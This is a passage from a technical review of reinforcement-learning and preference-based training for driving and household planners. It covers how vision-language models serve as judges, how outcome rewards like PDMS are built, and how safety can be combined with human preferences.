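All four single-intent versions peaked and then declined. When DIAL reached its best score during training, they trailed it by 0.67 to 1.98 points, and each had fallen below its starting score. DIAL also declined modestly after its peak.

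Picking an intent at random worked better than picking the one that matches the top-rated path. A group built around the best manoeuvre soon consists of near-identical good plans, while random choice varies the intent from one batch to the next.

The score on the full set of 438 sequences rose much further, from 7.37 to 8.63. That set includes the training scenes, and it is possible to work out their share:

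| | 100 test sequences | 338 training sequences (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL before reinforcement learning | 7.70 | 7.27 |
| DIAL at its best test score | 8.21 | 8.76 |
| Curious-VLA before reinforcement learning | 5.81 | 5.83 |
| Curious-VLA at its best test score | 5.95 | 7.51 |

DIAL gained almost three times as much on scenes it had trained on as on new ones. For comparison, Lu and colleagues retrained Curious-VLA, a competing planner that outputs action tokens. It improved greatly on its training scenes but hardly at all on new ones. With so few rated scenes, a planner can learn which paths score highly in each scene without learning what makes a path good.

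The 8.21 is also somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues used the 100 test sequences to choose which training checkpoint to report. They also used those sequences to compare settings for the number of samples and the reward. They report one split and no margins of error. A single sequence can score anywhere from 4 to 10, so four sequences moving from worst to best would be enough to account for the 0.22-point gap between DIAL and the random version. The finding that every single-intent version does worse is more trustworthy than the size of any one gap. Testing on Waymo's 1,505 withheld test scenes would give a more reliable score.

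Lu and colleagues also quote a score of 8.5 for RAP, an earlier planner that generates 64 plans and uses a learned rater to choose one. That score would beat DIAL's single path, but they don't report RAP's score on their 100 sequences, so it is hard to tell whether generating many plans and choosing well is better than retraining the planner.

### Two loopholes in the reward, and a possible new one

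Lu and colleagues test their planner with the original Rater Feedback Score but train it on an altered version, because they expected a planner to exploit the original in two ways.

Plans are scored only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a plan could follow the cyclist perfectly at those two times and still swerve two metres into the oncoming lane at 4 seconds without losing a point. Checking every second from 1 to 5 catches most such errors.

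The ordinary score also takes the best match among the three rated paths. A planner can therefore settle for whichever well-rated path is easiest to hit in the training scenes. The altered reward adds up the matches with all three, giving more weight to paths with higher ratings. At a checkpoint $a$ it is

$$\tilde R_a=\sum_p \frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\;y_p\,d_{p,a}$$

where $y_p$ is the rating of path $p$ and $d_{p,a}$ is 1 for a plan within tolerance of that path and shrinks towards 0 outside it. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving. (This $\tau$ is a setting that controls how much the highest rating dominates. Lu and colleagues used 0.3.)

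With the cyclist ratings of 10, 8 and 6, the weights are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. At 5 seconds, a plan exactly on the "follow" path scores 5.9, one on "hang back" scores 3.2, and one on "overtake now" scores 1.8. The ordinary rule would give 10, 8 and 6, so the lower-rated paths now score much lower relative to the top-rated one.

Adding up matches can, however, reward a compromise between two paths more than the path the rater liked best. The "follow" path ends 25 metres ahead in the lane, and the "overtake now" path ends 34 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. A plan that ends halfway between them, 29.5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, leaves the car halfway out of its lane beside a bicycle. Because this plan is within tolerance of both paths, it earns both rewards, 6.4 in total, while following the rater's preferred path exactly earns 5.9.

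This calculation covers one checkpoint in one invented scene, and the checks at earlier moments could cancel the benefit. The DIAL results don't show that the planner learned to do this. Still, a change meant to prevent cheating has reintroduced the fault that comes from averaging the recorded drives of people who followed and people who swung out.

The experiments support the weighting more than the extra checks. With the ordinary reward, DIAL's best test score was 7.99, no better than the random single-intent version trained on the altered reward. Adding only the weighted sum raised it to 8.15, while adding only the checks at every second gave 7.97. The 7.97 is weak evidence about whether the extra checks are useful, because the ordinary score used for testing can't detect a swerve at 4 seconds, so finding out would require looking at the paths.

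### Should turning compete with going straight?

*DiffusionDriveV2* takes nearly the opposite approach to forming GRPO groups. It starts from a set of anchors, which are template paths for different manoeuvres, and mostly compares paths generated from the same anchor, with only restricted comparison between anchors. The paper warns that comparing distinct intentions, such as turning and going straight, can lead to further mode collapse, where the planner's samples converge towards one manoeuvre.

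If going straight is usually right, turning will repeatedly score lower in groups that contain both, however well the planner turns.

Reinforcement learning made DIAL's paths more alike but their scores more varied. Lu and colleagues generated one path for each of the eight intents in every scene. The average distance between paths fell from 6.43 metres before reinforcement learning to 4.17 after, while the standard deviation of their scores rose from 0.52 to 0.75. In the random single-intent version, the distance was only 2.40 metres. The version built on the top-rated path kept its paths 7.08 metres apart but scored worse. Distance between paths is evidently not the kind of variety that matters, because paths can be far apart and all be bad.

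Lu and colleagues conclude that the more diversity remains after training, the higher the final score. They measure diversity by how much the score improves when raters' scores are used to pick the best of sixteen paths. After training, this improvement is 2.04 points for DIAL and between 1.66 and 1.85 for the others. However, the best of DIAL's sixteen paths averages only 6.54 in this test, while its single path scores 8.21 in the main one. This may be because the diversity tests include intents that make no sense in the scene, and Lu and colleagues switched guidance off for at least part of the tests. These conditions also make the test a poor measure of how the planner would actually drive.

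Nobody has yet tested both kinds of group on the same planner with the same reward. *DiffusionDriveV2* reports a PDMS of 91.2, but PDMS is a rule-based score and can't be compared with a Rater Feedback Score.

### Nobody let either planner drive

TrajHF and DIAL use human judgement at opposite ends of the process. TrajHF's reward doesn't include anyone's opinion of the planner's own plans, but people who looked at its final output could tell that the style had changed. DIAL's reward comes from people's ratings of particular paths, but nobody rated the plans it learned to produce. Having five people compare DIAL's plans with the original planner's, as the TrajHF team did with its own, would be an easy way to find out whether people can see the improvement. Doing this throughout training would take far more human effort, which VL-DPO tries to avoid by having a vision-language model do the comparing.

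Both teams scored single plans for recorded scenes, so the planner that uses the oncoming lane to get around people in the road never had to finish the manoeuvre. The oncoming driver might brake in time, or the planner might pull out and have no good way back as the other car approaches, because its aggressive training clips show drivers who completed the manoeuvre.

DIAL has another weakness that only continuous driving would expose. Its classifier picks an intent from scratch each time the planner runs. If it picks "change lane left" and then "decelerate" half a second later, raters may consider each plan good, but the car will still waver across the centre line.

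*Drive As You Like* (2025) tests style training in both open and closed loop on the nuPlan driving benchmark. It uses GRPO to give a diffusion planner several driving styles, which a passenger can switch between without retraining. The paper reports competitive driving overall, but also finds that optimising directly for one style can change the car's behaviour while making its planning worse in general. TrajHF optimised for one style, aggressive driving, and its published tests would not have detected such a decline.

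## Can a vision-language model stand in for the human rater?

A planner's plans change as it trains, so people have to judge the new ones too. Suppose a planner proposes 12 paths for each scene. Finding the best one by comparing two at a time takes 11 comparisons, or a little over three minutes at the 18 seconds per comparison that Zhuang and colleagues recorded. Labeling the 2,037 training scenes in *WOD-E2E* once would take 112 hours, which is manageable for a company like Waymo. Labeling NVIDIA's public collection of over 300,000 driving clips once would take about 16,500 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

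Some developers replace the human rater with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. This is known as AI feedback. The preference labels then come from the model instead of people, but the training method can stay the same.

### How VL-DPO gets its labels

VL-DPO, which Xu and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University and Waymo, uses two models. The planner is a motion-prediction model that generates movements as tokens. The judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team used without any extra training. Labelling a scene takes five steps:

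1. The planner samples 12 possible paths for the next five seconds.
2. Software draws each path on its own top-down map, with the lanes and other road users, and combines the 12 maps into one picture. It adds front camera images from the present and the previous four seconds, the car's speed and the route instruction.
3. A fixed series of questions asks Gemini to describe the scene, find the objects that matter, explain how they relate to each other, predict what they will do, identify risks and recommend a manoeuvre.
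4. Gemini picks one of the 12 paths.
5. Software pairs that path with each of the other 11, and DPO trains the planner on the 11 pairs.

The car doesn't need Gemini while driving, which matters because large models are slow. Giving the planner Gemini's recommended manoeuvre as an input worked nearly as well, but the car would then have to wait for Gemini's output while driving.

In the 11 pairs, every unchosen path counts as equally bad. If eight of the 12 paths follow the cyclist and barely differ, picking one of them makes the other seven rejected examples, just like a path that cuts in front of the bicycle.

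### Where did the improvement come from?

Xu and colleagues report that the Rater Feedback Score rose by 11.94% compared with the pretrained planner, and that the average distance from the raters' favourite path fell by 10.01%. But the final planner had also learned by imitating the highest-rated path in each scene, and finding that path took human raters. The team tested the parts separately:

| Further training | Rater Feedback Score | Average distance from top-rated path |
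|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

(The 10.01% is measured from 3.195 metres, which the paper gives elsewhere for the same pretrained planner. Measured from the 3.11 metres here, the reduction is 7.6%.)

Imitating the raters' favourite paths accounted for 0.55 of the 0.87-point gain, and Gemini's pairs added the other 0.32. Without imitation, Gemini's pairs raised the score by only 0.15 and moved the planner further from those paths. This is good evidence that AI feedback can add to human ratings, but much weaker evidence that it can replace them.

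Other researchers will struggle to reproduce the results that use human ratings, because Waymo has released few of those ratings. The planner also relied on road maps and vehicle tracks from Waymo's proprietary software. Xu and colleagues warn that their scores therefore can't be compared with those on the public leaderboard.

### Were Gemini's labels better than people's?

The planner trained on Gemini's pairs scored 8.16, compared with 8.01 for the one trained on human pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's pairs gave the planner richer information about what to avoid. Human ratings can be noisy and provided only three pairs per scene, while Gemini's choice provided 11.

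Counting pairs exaggerates the difference. All 11 pairs come from one choice among 12 paths, which carries at most $\log_2 12 = 3.6$ bits of information, while a full ranking of three paths carries up to $\log_2 6 = 2.6$ bits. The choice does not show how Gemini would order the other 11 paths.

The two sets of labels also covered different paths. Waymo's raters scored paths from a separate motion model, whereas Gemini chose among the planner's own. Labels on the planner's own paths can correct mistakes it makes, whether a person or Gemini supplies them. To find out whether Gemini is the better judge, the team would need people to choose from the same 12 paths.

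The gap is small, too. If the test used all 479 scenes with released ratings, raising 12 of them from the minimum score of 4 to a perfect 10 would produce it. The paper gives no margins of error. The planner trained on human pairs also stayed closer to the raters' favourite path.

The experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation for the improvement. The paths Gemini picked from the pretrained planner's samples scored 7.30 on average, while the planner's own most probable path scored 7.23 and the path in the middle of the 12 scored 7.29. Software that always labeled the middle path as the winner and built the 11 pairs the same way might therefore produce much of the same improvement. Xu and colleagues don't report testing this.

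They think Gemini's lead over the most probable path is small because the score tolerates some deviation from each rated path. Measured by distance from the raters' favourite path, Gemini's picks beat the most probable path by 7.79%, so the picks probably contain some useful information.

### How often do models agree with people?

Xu and colleagues compare average scores but don't report how often Gemini chose the path that people rated highest. Other researchers have measured agreement directly, and models without special training did badly.

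*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired recorded human drives with alternative paths in scenes that rule-based scores often misjudge, such as a driver leaving the lane slightly to pass a stopped vehicle. One of the researchers labelled all 1,166 test pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with 55.2% of those labels and its o3 model with 53.3%; random guessing would give 50%.

A smaller model that the team trained for the task scored much higher, at 76.0%. But the recorded human drive was the preferred path in 78.2% of the test pairs, so a judge could do well just by recognising which path a person had driven. The training labels made this shortcut more likely, because for more than half of the training pairs the team assumed that the human drive was better. GPT-5 labelled the rest.

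When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the two paths, their trained judge also switched its choice in about 18% of pairs. The same model without the training did so in about 25%.

Clearer instructions may help a lot. In pairs that differed only in how far the car got, GPT-5 matched 82% of the labels after the team gave it instructions based on the human annotator's guidelines. Always choosing the human drive would have matched 60%. Some of the disagreement elsewhere may come from instructions that didn't explain what the annotator valued.

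In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked the simpler question of whether a model can tell reasonable driving from unreasonable driving. They report a 56.6% chance that Gemini 3.1 scores a reasonable drive higher than an unreasonable one, and a 48.6% chance that GPT-5.4 does. Random scoring would give 50%. At one score cut-off, GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of the drives correctly, but a program that called every drive reasonable would do equally well.

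Both tests used deliberately difficult scenes, and neither included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement is probably higher in ordinary traffic, and newer models may do better. Given these results, though, it is risky to assume that a general-purpose model can judge driving just because its explanations sound sensible.

### Let the model choose the rules and software do the measuring

Sun, Xie and colleagues attribute much of the problem to poor spatial precision. A model may recognise that a cyclist needs room but misjudge whether a path leaves one metre or two.

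In their own judge, the model decides which rules matter in the scene, and ordinary software takes the measurements and applies the rules. When a bus blocks the lane, for example, the model can switch off the rule about staying in the lane while the software still checks for collisions. After training on human labels, this judge agreed with 82.8% of the preferences in a cleaned-up set of 862 *DriveCritic* pairs, compared with 70.5% for always choosing the recorded drive. The team hasn't yet used the judge to train a planner.

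*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides the work in a similar way to train robot arms. A vision-language model splits a task into stages, such as grasping a box and carrying it to a pot. Another vision model finds key points on the objects, and a language model writes a cost function for each stage. Software then calculates the costs from the positions of those points.

Each attempt $\zeta$ gets the score

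$$R(\zeta)=\lambda_1\log\pi(\zeta)+\lambda_2\prod_i e^{-C_i}+\lambda_3 I_{\text{success}}$$

where $\pi(\zeta)$ is the probability that the robot's current model produces the attempt, $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$, and $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise. The $\lambda$ values are weights. Suppose grasping costs 0.1 and carrying the box close to an obstacle costs 0.7. The product is then $e^{-0.8}=0.45$. A wider route that lowers the carrying cost to 0.2 raises it to $e^{-0.3}=0.74$.

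Software pairs the highest-scoring attempts with the lowest-scoring ones, and a version of DPO trains the robot on these pairs of whole attempts. The process then repeats with new attempts.

On real robots, the average success rate was 50.3%, compared with 32.3% after imitation alone. In simulation, the full method succeeded 43.1% of the time. Removing the model-written costs reduced this to 36.8%, and removing the success flag reduced it to 34.4%. The language model's costs therefore helped, but so did the success flag, which records an outcome (whether the robot finished the job) rather than a preference.

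Zhang and colleagues could also change the robot's priorities by adjusting the costs. A version trained for safety cut the real robot's collision rate from 53% to 30%. A version trained for efficiency took fewer steps, but its collision rate was 58%, slightly higher than that of the robot trained by imitation. The experiments show that the costs can steer a robot, but nobody compared the automatic rankings with human ones, so we don't know whether people would rank the robot's attempts the same way.

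### Two other ways to use a model's judgement

In *CLIP-RLDrive*, Doroudian and Taghavifar (2024) used a much simpler judge to train a car to turn left at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The judge was CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. They adapted it with 500 pictures of the junction, each paired with a one-sentence instruction. During training, the car earned a bonus whenever it slowed down, kept its speed or sped up as CLIP recommended.

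They tested this bonus with two learning algorithms, running 100 test drives for each planner. With one other vehicle on the road, the results were:

| Algorithm | Success without CLIP | Success with CLIP | Collisions without CLIP | Collisions with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (DQN) | 70% | 96% | 30% | 4% |
| PPO | 78% | 38% | 22% | 8% |

The PPO car with CLIP ran out of time in 54% of its drives. It collided less often, but mainly because it often failed to get through the junction. Guidance from CLIP that helps one learning algorithm can evidently make another perform worse. The paper describes the driving as human-aligned, but no human raters judged it.

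In *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping people involved and using a language model to interpret their reactions. A person wearing sensors would drive in a simulator alongside the automated car. If the person's heart rate jumped during a manoeuvre, the language model could record a preference against it. This would avoid asking people to judge every frame, which the team considers impractical.

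The cause of a reaction may be unclear, as with the brain signals that Zhuang and colleagues used. The paper is an early demonstration of GPT-4o connected to a driving simulator. It includes no trained planner and no test of whether GPT-4o interprets reactions correctly.

### The same mistake in every scene

When a vision-language model replaces the human rater, its choice is a proxy for the rater's judgment, which is itself a proxy for good driving. DPO then trains the planner to match the model's choice, even if it is wrong.

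Human raters' mistakes partly cancel out if they are independent. If each rater has a 30% chance of missing that a path passes too close to a cyclist, a majority of five will miss it about 16% of the time. But if a model consistently misjudges that gap, asking it five times won't help, and having it label another 100,000 scenes will reinforce the mistake in the planner. Human raters can share errors too, especially if they all look at the same misleading picture, but shared errors are much more likely with one model and one prompt.

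Developers can best answer this objection by checking the finished planner against human ratings that they didn't use in training. Xu and colleagues did this, and the planner's score went up. If Gemini's preferences had been generally and badly wrong, the score should have gone down.

But the Rater Feedback Score can't detect every kind of mistake. Its tolerance can hide a pass that is half a metre too close to a cyclist, and vision-language models are bad at judging distances like that. The choice of test scenes may also hide mistakes, because Waymo's automatic search for unusual scenes relied partly on multimodal language models, and the raters never saw any hazard that the search missed.

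Raters could check Gemini's choices directly by comparing each one with another of the 12 paths. Rating 400 scenes at 18 seconds each would take about two hours and estimate the agreement rate to within about five percentage points. Choosing scenes with cyclists, or any other group of interest, would also show whether the disagreements were concentrated there.

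## How do measured task outcomes enter the training signal?

People usually judge a plan before the vehicle or robot carries it out, so a plan they prefer can still fail. An overtake may seem to have enough room on a rater's screen, but the car may then clip a parked van. A robot's plan to put a mug in the cupboard can seem sound even if the cupboard is shut and the plan includes no step to open it.

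An outcome reward is a score that software computes from what happened, or from what a simulator predicts would happen. It can reflect whether a car hit anything, how far it got, or whether a robot got a mug into the cupboard. Software can score millions of plans this way, and it can measure distances that human raters and vision-language models tend to misjudge. But the reward covers only what engineers chose to measure, so a car can pass every check and still drive in a way people dislike.

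### The formula behind PDMS

PDMS is an outcome reward. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, took the formula from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses it to choose among its candidate paths.

A simulated controller drives the car along the planner's single four-second plan, correcting its steering and speed ten times a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the resulting drive is

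$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner found it could cover safely.
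- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes so close to another vehicle that keeping its speed and heading would soon cause a crash. Otherwise it is 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits and 0 if they don't.

NC and DAC work as gates because they multiply everything else. Suppose the car overtakes the cyclist and makes 90% of the possible progress:

| What happens | Calculation | PDMS |
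|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0.958 |
| The car swerves too sharply for comfort | (4.5 + 5 + 0)/12 | 0.792 |
| The car has a near miss | (4.5 + 0 + 2)/12 | 0.542 |
| The car leaves the road | 0 × (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12 | 0 |

The weights imply some odd trade-offs. A car that makes no progress but is otherwise faultless scores 7/12, or 0.583, the same as a car that makes full progress with one near miss.

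*NAVSIM* reports that giving the three weighted terms equal weights did not change the order of the top three entries in its 2024 competition. This suggests that the choice of weights may have little effect on how finished planners rank, but a planner trained on the score could still learn different behaviour from different weights.

Papers multiply PDMS by 100 and average it over thousands of scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the PDMS formula to the averaged columns in a results table. For one planner described below, this gives 88.2 instead of the correct 90.0. The result is too low because it treats failures as if they were spread across scenes, when they tend to occur in the same ones. A car that crashes, for example, has usually failed the time-to-collision check as well.

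A newer version, EPDMS, adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), it also does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule that the recorded human driver broke in the same scene. Neither version uses human ratings of driving quality.

### Plan-R1 learns to imitate, then to follow rules

*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-stage training used for chatbots to a small planner. The planner has about 5 million parameters and generates motion tokens that each cover half a second, but it contains no language model.

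The planner first learned to imitate recorded driving from the nuPlan dataset. The team found speeding in about 11.2% of the training scenes, so a planner that imitates those drivers well will also speed.

GRPO then trained the planner on a reward built like PDMS. The reward is zero if the car leaves the road or hits a road user or obstacle. Otherwise it is a weighted sum of time to collision (weight 5), comfort (2), keeping to the speed limit (2) and progress (1). A frozen copy of the imitation-trained model moves the other vehicles, so they respond to the car.

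These are closed-loop results on one nuPlan test set, where 100 is best:

| Training | Overall, others replay recordings | Overall, others react | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.61 | 82.81 | 94.83 | 91.64 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 88.65 | 88.35 | 93.87 | 94.11 |
| Imitation, then modified GRPO | 91.23 | 90.04 | 97.32 | 91.94 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the overall score but made the collision score worse, even though any collision cuts the reward to zero. Tang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives tiny differences in reward as much weight as large ones.

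If four plans get rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 because the first one hits a cyclist, the first plan's advantage is −1.73. It is also −1.73 if four safe plans get 0.99, 1, 1 and 1 because the first is slightly over the speed limit. Such trivial faults are far more common than crashes.

The modified version subtracts the mean but divides by the same constant, 0.1, in every scene. The crash then gets −6.75 and the slight speeding −0.075, so the crash counts 90 times as much.

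The arithmetic behind this explanation is more convincing than the measured drop. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 261 scenes, so the fall from 94.83 to 93.87 amounts to two or three collisions, and the modified version's gain over ordinary GRPO amounts to about nine. The team gives no margins of error for these figures.

Tang and colleagues also removed reward terms one at a time. Without the progress term, the collision score rose slightly to 97.70, but progress fell to 68.95 because the car tended to lag behind or stay still. Without the speed-limit term, progress rose to 98.02 and the collision score fell to 94.83. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for more progress, and Plan-R1's engineers did so when they chose the terms and weights.

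### DriveDPO turns scores into preference pairs

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses PDMS to create training pairs for DPO. Its planner, which also has no language model, assigns a probability to each of 8,192 template paths.

In the first stage, the planner learns to match a target that mixes closeness to the human driver's path with PDMS. The published formula uses logarithms, but it is equivalent to

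$$p(a)\;\propto\;\text{Sim}(a)^{0.1}\times\text{PDMS}(a)$$

where $\text{Sim}(a)$ is higher for paths $a$ that lie closer to the human one. The small exponent lets PDMS dominate. If path A has ten times the similarity of path B, that multiplies its share by only $10^{0.1}=1.26$. With a PDMS of 0.5 against 0.9 for path B, path A still loses, by 0.63 to 0.9. A path that leaves the road gets a probability of zero, however human it looks.

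The second stage applies DPO. The planner samples 1,024 paths for a scene, and software picks the one with the highest target probability as the preferred path. As the rejected path, it picks the one closest to the human driver's among those with a PDMS below 0.3. In the cyclist scene, that could be an overtake that follows the driver's path almost exactly but hits the bicycle. Such pairs train the planner on cases where a small change of path makes a large difference to safety.

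| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Human path only | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO on the best and worst paths | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO with human-like but unsafe paths rejected | 90.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding PDMS to the training target, and DPO added the last 1.2 points. Training on PDMS alone gave a lower PDMS than training on both PDMS and the human path. Shang and colleagues say the planner trained only on rules drove aggressively. The human path may also help by singling out one sensible option when hundreds of paths have nearly the same score.

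The score of 90.0 was a record when the team published it. *Driving on Registers* (2026) has since reported a planner that beats all the others in its comparison and scores close to the recorded human drivers' 94.8.

PDMS supplied both the training signal and the test score, so a separate test is more informative. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation with 220 routes, DriveDPO completed 30.62% of routes without a violation, compared with 30.00% for the best older planner in the table, a difference of one or two routes. The table has no row for the planner before DPO, so it can't show whether the preference pairs helped.

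DriveDPO's pairs contain no new human judgement, although the paper describes the method as preference alignment. The recorded drives and the weights in PDMS came from people, but nobody compared the two paths in each pair and chose one. Adding more pairs would only apply the same formula to more paths. If the vehicle frightens a cyclist while passing but fails none of the five checks, the planner can't learn from these pairs to avoid doing so.

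### Checking a written plan against traffic rules

A plan in words has no path to measure, but software can check its logic. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, did this with plans from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

1. The model writes steps for a task such as turning right at a traffic light. It then rewrites them using a fixed list of conditions, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
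2. Software converts the steps into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next.
3. It combines this with a second automaton that describes how the lights, cars and pedestrians at the junction can change.
4. A program called a model checker searches the possible sequences of events for violations of 15 driving rules.
5. Of two plans for the same task, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred example. DPO then trains the model on about 3,000 such pairs.

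One rule is

$$\square\,\big(\neg\,\text{turn right}\;\vee\;\neg(\text{car from left}\vee\text{pedestrian at right})\big)$$

which means that at every moment, either the car isn't turning right or there is neither a car from the left nor a pedestrian on the right.

Before training, the model's plan was to wait for a green light, move forward, look left, check for pedestrians and then turn. The checker found that this plan fails if the light turns red and another car arrives from the left while the car is checking for pedestrians, because the plan doesn't include looking left again. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues argue that a person reading the plan would be unlikely to notice this. After training, the model wrote a plan that checks for the car and the pedestrian together and satisfies all the rules.

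The overall share of rules that the plans satisfied rose from 60% to 90%. The team also ran plans in the CARLA simulator, where all five measured rules held more often after training.

Counting rules gives each one equal weight, so a plan that turns into a pedestrian is penalised no more than one that ignores a stop sign. The count can also favour doing nothing. The paper's five example rules each forbid a movement or require a stop, so a plan that only stops would satisfy all of them. Adding rules about completing the task can fix this, and the method allows for such rules.

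The checker also tests plans on a simplified junction where the car always correctly detects whether a pedestrian is present. If a real camera fails to detect a pedestrian, a plan that passed every check can still cause an injury.

### A household planner rewarded for matching a reference plan

*RoboGPT-R1* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan household tasks, first by imitation and then with GRPO. In EB-ALFRED, a simulated test of household planning, the model's success rate was 1.33% before training, 42.00% after imitation and 55.33% after GRPO. On long tasks, GRPO raised the success rate from 26% to 50%. In EB-Habitat, a different simulator that the training didn't cover, the success rate was 14.67% for the untrained model and 22.00% for the final planner.

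The tests measured whether the robot completed the task, but the reward didn't. It gave 20% of the weight to correct formatting and 80% to the overlap between the model's plan and a reference plan. The overlap is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, divided by the length of the reference plan.

Suppose the reference plan is to find the mug, pick it up, find the cupboard, open it and put the mug in. A plan that leaves out opening the cupboard matches four of the five steps and scores 0.8 for overlap, although the mug never goes in. Another plan opens the cupboard first, fetches the mug, returns and puts it in. This plan works, but it also matches only four steps in order and scores 0.8.

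This makes the reward a looser form of imitation rather than a true outcome reward. It still worked much better than a reward for matching the reference step by step, which raised the average success rate only to 43.67% and lowered success on long tasks from 26% to 20%. This may be because one extra action early in a plan can shift every later step so that it no longer matches the reference.

The GRPO stage also benefited from a larger collection of related tasks. Repeating the stage on the original data alone gave only 44.33%.

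Simulators can check real success too, as in the work on GRAPE and LLM-Personalize.

### When the controller spoils a good plan

An outcome reward can penalise the planner for the controller's error. Suppose the planner leaves 1.5 metres for the cyclist, but a gust of wind pushes the car 0.6 metres towards the cyclist and the overtake fails a one-metre clearance check. If the other three plans in its GRPO group succeed equally well, the overtake gets an advantage of −1.73. Training then makes the planner less likely to produce that plan, even though the plan was sound.

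Existing methods differ in whether the reward includes the controller's performance. DriveDPO's scores come from NAVSIM, which measures the path after its controller has driven it, so they depend on the quality of both the plan and the steering. Plan-R1 computes its reward from the predicted path and uses a controller only during testing. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues assume that every action succeeds. Leaving out the controller keeps its errors from lowering the planner's reward, but then the planner can't learn which plans are too hard to carry out.

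A simulator makes it possible to score each plan twice, once as if the car followed it exactly and once as the controller drives it:

| Followed exactly | As driven | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The plan is sound | Reward it |
| Succeeds | Fails | Bad luck, or a plan the controller can't follow | Run it again with different disturbances |
| Fails | Succeeds | A tracking error happened to help | Don't reward the plan |
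| Fails | Fails | The plan is at fault | Penalise it |

Repeated runs help with the ambiguous case. If the overtake fails once in 20 runs, its average reward barely falls. If it fails 15 times, the planner should avoid it, even if a better controller could have managed it, because the real car will use the same controller as the test runs. The planner might learn to leave two metres instead. If engineers later improve the controller, the planner will keep leaving two metres until they retrain it.

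Training also has to credit the right part of a plan. Ordinary GRPO gives the whole plan one advantage, but Plan-R1 scores collisions, near misses and comfort at each half-second step, and credits each motion token using only the scores from its step onward. If the car pulls out well but cuts back in too early, a penalty near the end still affects the earlier tokens. However, comfort and safety scores from the first part don't affect the tokens for the cut back in. Progress and speeding depend on the whole path, so every token gets the same value for those.

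A robot can similarly log whether each skill worked. If the gripper drops the mug, training can then avoid penalizing the planner's decision to fetch it.

### Four ways to combine preferences with outcomes

Suppose engineers have a reward model that predicts how people would rate each plan for the cyclist scene, and a simulator that estimates its collision risk. People like the fast overtake best, but it is also the most dangerous. The numbers are illustrative:

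| Plan | Predicted rating | Collision risk | Weighted sum | Gated reward, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now, fast | 9.0 | 2% | 7.00 | 8.82 |
| Overtake later, gently | 8.5 | 0.5% | 8.00 | 8.46 |
| Follow | 7.0 | 0.05% | 6.95 | 7.00 |
| Hang back | 5.0 | 0.01% | 4.99 | 5.00 |

**A weighted sum** scores each option as $u-\lambda p$, where $u$ is the rating, $p$ is the collision risk and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a collision, in rating points. With $\lambda=100$, the gentle overtake scores highest. The fast overtake scores highest when $\lambda$ is below 33, following when it is between 333 and 5,000, and hanging back when it is above 5,000.

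**A multiplicative gate** gives a plan its full rating if the simulated run is free of collisions and zero if it isn't. The average reward is $u(1-p)$, where $u$ is the plan's rating and $p$ is its probability of collision. A 2% risk therefore lowers the fast overtake's average reward by only 2%, and the most dangerous plan gets the highest average reward. The gate penalizes only crashes that occur in the simulation, and 98 in 100 runs of the fast overtake don't contain one.

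Gates also work poorly with reward models trained on comparisons, because the ratings these models produce have no natural zero. If every rating is 100 points higher, the gentle overtake gets the highest gated reward instead. If the ratings are negative, a crash with a reward of zero scores higher than a safe plan rated −1. PDMS and Plan-R1 avoid this because the scores they gate can't fall below zero.

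**Strict priority** compares risk first and uses preferences only to break ties. It would pick hanging back over following even if people rated hanging back 0 and following 10. Estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so preferences would hardly ever matter. Engineers can treat all risks below some level as tied, which makes the rule much more like a constraint.

With **a constraint**, the designers set a limit on risk, and the system picks the plan people like best among those that meet it. If the limit is 0.1%, both overtakes are too risky, so the car follows the cyclist. The designers also have to specify what the car does when no plan meets the limit, such as taking the least risky one.

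The constraint seems the best of the four for this case. People can debate a limit of one collision in 1,000 attempts more easily than a price of 100 rating points, and their preferences still decide between plans that meet it. (One in 1,000 would be far too high for a manoeuvre that cars perform every day.)

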